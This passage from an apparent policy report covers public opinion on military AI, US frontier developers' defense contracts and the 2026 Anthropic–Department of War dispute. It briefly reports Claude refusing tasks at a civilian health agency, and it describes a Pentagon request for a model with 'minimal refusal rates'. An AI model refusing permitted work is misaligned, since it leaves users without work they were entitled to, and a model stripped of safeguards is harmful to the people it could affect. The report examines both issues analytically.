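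Much of the opposition in that experiment therefore depended on a belief about the technology, which better technology could overturn. However, the advantage offered was fewer civilian deaths rather than victory over a rival.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, came closer to testing the effect of a rival, in a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of the weapons. The null result suggests that facing a hostile state doesn't necessarily increase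 support for autonomous weapons more than facing a terrorist group does. It doesn't contradict Horowitz, because fighting an aggressive state is different from learning that a rival is building the same weapon.

### Nuclear weapons and claimed military advantage

People say they find nuclear weapons abhorrent, so survey experiments on nuclear use are a harder test of whether a taboo can survive a claim of military advantage. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory in Syria. In one version, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy the laboratory, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39 percent preferred the nuclear strike and 52 percent were willing to approve it. The paper concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them largely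 by their military usefulness.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino later gave three nationally representative groups of Americans mock news stories about a war with Iran, modeled on the American decision to bomb Japan in 1945. As Washington Monthly reported, the answers suggested that Americans don't treat the first use of nuclear weapons as a taboo and are only weakly committed to sparing civilians.

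Replications have complicated this result without overturning it. Carpenter describes one by Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein in which willingness to use nuclear weapons depended greatly on how many civilians would die. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran scenario. It finds no general human attitude to using nuclear weapons in war, since attitudes depend heavily on context and the individual. Experiments in the United States and India, which their author describes in Lawfare, randomly varied which country used the weapons. Even when a foreign country used them, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents were supportive, and support was no lower for an ally or partner than for their own government. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents didn't have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

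Other scholars doubt that such answers reveal much about real restraint. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes this literature's evidence as impressive but contested and argues that its theory is flawed. The historical record is another reason for caution, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though the United States has fought several enemies that had none. Either leaders are more reluctant than survey respondents, or respondents would be more reluctant if the decision were real.

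### Messages about racing China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of Americans by the AI governance research group GovAI, contains the most direct test of a China framing for AI. Every respondent first read that an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. Some then read one of three short articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The other two warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

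Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The Musk article reduced agreement with the first statement by 27 percent. The articles otherwise had little effect on people's answers, including the one about staying ahead of China.

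This null result is only weak evidence that the security framing has no effect, because even the respondents who saw no article had just read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding a further argument to that framing. It also asked about joint research and common safety standards, not about slowing down. Perhaps its most useful finding is that answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Americans weakly agreed with both, so a politician could claim public support for either policy.

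A better experiment would mention China to a random half of a large sample and then measure support for a pause or a treaty. No large published experiment seems to have done this. Two informal American tests of how to frame AI cooperation had 39 and 40 participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included an experiment on AI regulation in seven countries, but it varied the features of the rules, not the presence of a rival.

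### Polls about China and AI

In an ordinary poll everyone gets the same questions, so the results can't isolate the effect of how a question is framed. In an older poll by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 percent of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45 percent wanted the United States to do so and 25 percent did not. The same people probably answered both questions, and could easily have guessed that the second was meant to change their minds. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a similar shift in a Gallup poll, in which 48 percent of Americans at first opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it.

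The prospect of China taking the lead seems to matter less when pollsters ask about rules for AI in general. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reports a similar preference in another poll, but the Human Artistry Campaign, which lobbies for limits on AI, paid for it.

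RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view that the country is in a race for dominance. Support for leadership differs by party, however. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

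The polls on weapons and the polls on rules don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want the United States to match Chinese AI weapons and also want strict rules for commercial AI. Slowing the development of the most capable models would affect both AI weapons and commercial AI, so public support for a slowdown may depend on whether people think of those models mainly as products or as weapons.

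Support for regulation is also high in China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found the strongest support in China, Britain and the United States, and the weakest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. In an earlier survey of Chinese opinion reported by the Jamestown Foundation, 85.3 percent of respondents agreed that the government should regulate AI. Neither result shows that Chinese respondents would accept a slowdown, since a government can regulate AI while trying to develop it faster.

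Officials, who would make the decision, may also think differently from the public. British members of Parliament have taken part in an experiment on automated nuclear launch, but it measured how credible a threat seemed to them, not whether they would support restraint. Horowitz notes that most people know little about foreign policy and that elites shape their views by how they discuss an issue. An official who presents AI as a contest with China may therefore help create the opinion that later seems to justify the policy. Public opinion can still influence restraint, as it did before the 1963 test ban, but it had little chance to affect the hydrogen bomb decision.

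### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games put people in the position of decision-makers, although the decisions are still imaginary. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to spend its research capacity, and it can keep either choice secret. The designers scripted the order of AI advances, and a facilitator decides the results of the teams' actions, often by rolling dice.

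Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, academics, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. The breakdown of groups has no category for government officials.

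Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players already knew about those concerns. Some games included a pause before AI became so advanced, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

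Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several reasons cooperation failed. Teams often began to negotiate only near the end, under time pressure, and rarely prioritized audits of AI companies. American elections disrupted agreements, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. Most seriously, the side that was behind often saw the leader's AI as a threat to its survival, and in quite a few games it attacked to prevent the AI's deployment. The researchers came to think that a good outcome often required a prior agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. This fits the repeated game's result for lasting advantages.

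The rules also encouraged some of this behavior. As in the single-race models, the game has a final turn, so nobody needs to fear later retaliation. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it wanted to defect, which may have given some players the idea. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate. Most players were from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators observed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. Their portrayal of China as at least as careful about safety as the United States is evidence about what Western players expect, not about Chinese policy.

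The evidence consists mainly of the facilitators' recollections. Facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and the three who supplied the recollections had also helped design the game and write the paper. They used "few" and "common" instead of exact counts, which would be more useful. The games also can't isolate the effect of security framing, because all of them included rivalry between the United States and China. Facilitators could test that effect by briefing half the groups on winning the race and the other half on shared dangers, under the same rules.

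## Frontier AI developers in US defense since 2024

In Intelligence Rising, technology companies and governments are separate teams. Since 2024, the real American companies have begun supplying the US military, although several had previously restricted or ruled out military work. They are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A slowdown would bind them first, so it matters whether defense work has given them or the government new reasons to resist one.

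### From prohibition to supply

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. In January 2024 the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said it wanted to allow some national security work and was already helping a Pentagon research agency with cybersecurity.

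Anthropic says it has worked with the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on classified networks. That November it agreed to supply its Claude models to intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud service. The same week, Meta exempted American security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama license. Reuters had reported days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model without permission.

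In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on systems that detect and stop attacking drones, which was much closer to weapons than its cybersecurity work. In February 2025 Google edited a web page to remove its pledge on weapons and surveillance, under which it had in effect renounced a class of weapon for more than six years. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google's stated reason was geopolitical, but it also had a commercial reason because its main competitors had already entered the market.

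In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). In December, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026).

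### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). It set up seven projects whose leaders must demonstrate progress every month, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports.

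Two directives in the Department of War's AI strategy affect developers most. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, lists a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and a 180-day deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The 30-day goal doesn't require anyone to train models faster, and if developers released no new models, the department would have none to deploy. But it makes the armed forces a regular customer for each new generation of models, so officials would notice quickly if the supply stopped.

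### How a commercial model reaches the armed forces

The $200 million figure is a ceiling. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the four companies compete for individual orders, so a company might earn much less. The department did not disclose what it was paying under the 2026 agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

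The news outlet The Intercept sued for the 2025 contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Under a passage posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group, the companies also forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Officials may therefore learn early what the next models could do, which could make them either more cautious or more eager to acquire those models.

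Most models reach the military through an intermediary. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already run secure data centers for the Pentagon, so it can add models there instead of building its own facilities. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Claude mostly reached classified users through Palantir's software for Maven, the program Google had left. Nvidia and the startup Reflection instead offer open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify.

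Networks have security grades called Impact Levels. GenAI.mil operates at level 5, for sensitive but unclassified data. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that level 6 covers secret data and that level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. In February 2026, Claude was still the only model on the classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

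On 1 May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would supply AI for classified networks at levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". A Pentagon official said that some of the formal contracts were still to come. Newer suppliers told Reuters that the military now took less than three months to bring a product onto its secret and top-secret networks, down from 18 months or longer. Republic World carried the Reuters report as *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

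The military may also want a model that behaves differently from the public one. A contract document for OpenAI called for a version with "minimal refusal rates", one that would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents it received was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version but retracted this hours later. The dispute is unresolved, but by OpenAI's own account the department asked for such a model.

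### Office work, intelligence, planning and weapons

Most users probably use AI for office work. The department said in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million people, over 40 percent of those eligible, had used GenAI.mil in its first five months. They use it for tasks such as drafting documents and filling out travel forms. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a few measured examples, including an AI agent that cut a cyber task at one army division from 100 hours to 15, according to the leader of the task force that built it.

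Other users are less impressed. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The same official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, although the department had said in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The department may be counting simple custom chatbots as agents. Either way, the number of people who have tried GenAI.mil is a poor measure of how much the armed forces depend on it.

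Operational use is harder to observe but matters more for military value. Reuters reported that troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in the January 2026 operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but doesn't say what the model did. A model that summarizes intercepted messages contributes much less to an attack than one that proposes targets, and public accounts seldom distinguish between them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that even basic information is missing about what the Pentagon is adopting and how well it works.

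Autonomous weapons are a separate use, and the one that companies most often say they exclude. Which weapons count as autonomous can be unclear, because a person may approve each strike from a list of targets that software drew up.

### What companies forbid and how they could enforce it

The published limits resemble one another, but the companies differ in how much they could do about a violation.

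| Developer | Stated limits on military use | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions | Safety filters, cloud-only access, cleared staff, termination |
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Contract terms, which the department refused |
| Google | Human oversight and respect for international law, but no ban on weapons since 2025 | Depends on the contract |
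| SpaceX (Grok) | Lawful use | Depends on the contract |
| Nvidia (Nemotron) | Use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law | Little once a customer has its own copy |
| Meta (Llama) | License bans military use, but exempts US agencies and contractors | Little once a customer has its own copy |

The most detailed account a developer has published is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which says that the company runs the safety filters itself, keeps its models in the cloud, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. OpenAI can therefore update the filters and look for violations, and it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. The company argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access does make it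 hard to put the model inside a drone, but a model in a data center could still suggest targets to a person or another system.

The contract language that OpenAI published is also narrower than the limit the company has stated. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published extract dates the department's directive on autonomous weapons but elsewhere refers only to "applicable law", so the protection against later changes is less clear there.

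Anthropic refused to accept the "all lawful purposes" standard without the two exceptions it wanted. The department excluded the company as a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. The other companies could see that they might be excluded too if they refused. But the department doesn't reject every limit. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees its technology, described guardrails as "negotiable", and OpenAI got some into its contract.

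Enforcement also depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that he wanted to know whether suppliers had handed over their models' weights under the 2025 awards. A company that keeps the weights can withdraw its model, but if it has handed them over, the military keeps the version it has even if the company stops supplying new ones.

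### Employee opposition

The 2018 employee protest at Google achieved its immediate aim and produced a pledge that lasted until 2025. But Maven continued with other suppliers, so the protest changed Google's conduct while having little effect on the military's capability.

Protests in 2026 achieved less. In late April, hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work. They argued that its secrecy could hide harmful uses from them. Google signed a classified agreement the same week. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reported that technology workers also rallied behind Anthropic and urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow its example. Both companies signed the agreements of 1 May.

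Opposition may have had some effect on OpenAI's terms. The company announced its classified agreement on 27 February 2026 and faced a backlash. On 2 March it published extra wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. It also said the department had agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. OpenAI described the change as a clarification, so it is hard to tell how much the criticism influenced it.

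Employees probably have less influence now because their employers' competitors have all taken similar work. In 2018 Google could refuse a small contract at little cost and present itself as more principled than its competitors. By 2026 the government had shown that refusal could be expensive, and a company that withdrew would lose its place to a rival.

### Whether defense work makes a slowdown harder

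Revenue from defense contracts is a weak reason to expect them to change how fast companies develop AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If the Defense Department spent all of a $200 million contract evenly over two years, it would provide 1 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. SpaceX is an exception because it calls good relations with government agencies critical to its business, but it also sells them rocket launches and satellite services.

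The government can influence a company far more by threatening its business outside defense. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and the company disabled both models for every customer until the restrictions ended. Anthropic warned investors that its relations with the government could affect commercial customers and partners. Even a developer that earns little from the Pentagon may therefore avoid antagonizing it. But government pressure doesn't always push developers to move faster, since the Commerce Department's restrictions held models back.

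The armed forces don't yet seem to depend heavily on any one developer. The department said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in September Michael put the figure for classified systems at about 90 percent. Staff considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up, but they switched within months. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake.

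With several suppliers, the department loses little if one developer stops releasing models and has little reason to object, but it could not switch to another if all of them slowed down together. It could still use its existing models, and the complaints about GenAI.mil suggest that it has yet to make full use of those. That would do little to reassure officials who believe Michael's claim that "speed defines victory in the AI era."

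The department also has reasons to want AI developed carefully. An unreliable model could mislead a commander, and a capable one could expose secrets by combining documents that are harmless on their own. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing, and a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary model testing run by the NSA. But testing models before they are used need not slow their training. The directive is also a policy rather than a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of it.

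Lobbying and hiring could bring military priorities into company policy. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The increase came as it took on defense work, but it was also lobbying on copyright, energy and regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, came to lead the company's national security initiatives. In November 2026 she urged negotiators to be careful about what information they give China and what they can expect in return. That advice is sensible given the monitoring trade-off, and someone with no Pentagon background might have given it too. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, federal testing of advanced models, and annual audits,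 though these govern how companies use and check AI more than how fast they develop it.

None of this shows that a developer rejected a slowdown because of a defense contract. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI was supplying the military at the time, so defense work doesn't prevent a pause. Companies that already wanted to move fast may also have been more willing to accept defense work, in which case the contracts would result from that attitude rather than cause it.

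Internal records would be the best evidence of an effect. They might show executives citing military commitments when they decided against a delay, or officials pressing a company to end one. Another sign would be a company withholding a model from the public but still delivering it to the armed forces. Comparing companies is less promising, because the Pentagon gave its 2025 awards to four leading developers at once. Anthropic's exclusion is hard to treat as a natural experiment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down some months afterwards, but he had warned about the dangers of AI for years before the company lost its defense work.

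### Chinese developers

Chinese developers also have military ties, but outsiders know much less about the terms. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies it says work with the Chinese military. Tencent called the listing a mistake. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, so a company there would struggle to refuse openly as Anthropic did.

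American officials who make these accusations are also defending export controls on China, and they rarely publish their evidence. Chinese military procurement notices are a more independent source, but they show what a unit wanted to buy and seldom whether it worked. They are also weak evidence of whether a developer consented, because Chinese companies release many of their models openly. A notice that mentions DeepSeek may mean only that a unit planned to run a model anyone can download.

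## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and within a week the Department of War excluded the company from its supply chain. The dispute tests whether a supplier can keep a restriction on its product when the government considers the restriction a security matter. Much of the public information about it comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on undisputed facts.

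### What each side wanted

The department had accepted restrictions on Claude before. Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, had a looser usage policy than the commercial model. By January 2026 the policy allowed users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. After vetting the company for 18 months, the department cleared it to support Top Secret work while these limits were in force.

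In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on autonomous lethal force and surveillance. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force on its own, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to stay within the law therefore did not answer his concern. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

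The department held that the government decides which lawful uses to make of its tools. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends this position on democratic grounds, arguing that decisions about the conduct of war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

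NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, Anthropic's two exceptions would have had little effect on the Pentagon's work at the time. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them for permission to go beyond a limit. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but Michael saw it as a demand for a role in operational decisions.

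### From contract talks to exclusion

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. The record Lin reviewed doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

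Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that it was essential to national security.

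Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

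The negotiations had not quite ended. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." But the department already had another supplier in OpenAI, which had announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Other companies had announced agreements by May.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin suspended the one before her on 26 March, along with the orders by Trump and Hegseth. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict",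 and sided with the government.

Both statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Kind of conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Need for hostile intent | Yes | No |
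| Retaliation for speech | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld two to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly. Her evidence included Hegseth's description of the company as arrogant and Michael's email of 4 March, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

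The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because government lawyers had argued in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of its contract. If they believed that, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting the department's terms.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive makes no difference, though he had no reason to doubt that its intentions were "noble". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority rejected the retaliation claim because the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy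 for years and kept seeking a deal after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI. The majority concluded that the department had excluded the company over a contract term.

The two courts agree about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit accepted Lin's view that section 3252 requires hostile intent and that Anthropic had none. They disagree about the government's motive, but they were judging different actions, because Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A contract dispute is enough to explain why the department stopped using Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for their civilian work.

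### Whether Claude might fail in an operation

The government's safety argument depends partly on what Anthropic could do to a model the military was already using. In a 2 March memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicts this. Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and the government has since backed away from the claim that the company had the access to do so.

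Refusals built in during training are a more realistic danger. Anthropic trains each new model before the department tests it, and tests can miss a refusal that only an unusual situation would trigger. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". There is little evidence that this had happened to the military. The known refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin's record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

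Other suppliers' models could also refuse or behave unexpectedly. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in having said openly which uses it wouldn't accept. That gave the department a reason to prefer a more accommodating supplier, but the department also learned more about where Claude might be unsuitable than it would have if Anthropic had said nothing.

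### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

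The ruling's consequences lend some support to the dissent. National Law Review points out that the ruling could apply to any online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, since that company could also deny the government a service. If so, almost every software supplier is a potential supply-chain risk, and the secretary can choose which ones to exclude. The majority answers that judges should defer to the secretary on national security. According to Steptoe, the court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor for that reason.

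On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the company's right to respond, and that the court ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

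In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do so, but a forecast would also need to count the similar requests it turned down. No decision on the petition had been reported by the start of December 2026, so the exclusion remained in force.

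### What contractors must do

Because of the California ruling, Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic has no legal force. Contractors may use Claude for their other customers, but the surviving exclusion bars it from their work for the Pentagon. National Law Review advises them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to check for indirect uses of Anthropic's products.

What counts as work for the Pentagon is often unclear. The procurement rule covers products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract". A company that designs a missile part with Claude would clearly break the rule, but it may or may not cover a company whose accounting software runs on Claude. Contractors have also received differently worded requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some may drop Claude completely because that is easier than separating its uses,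 which would give the government part of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

The department has not clarified the rule. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that contractors could not have Anthropic's products on certain systems, even if they weren't using the products for a government contract. That restriction may go beyond what the statute allows.

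### What the dispute cost Anthropic

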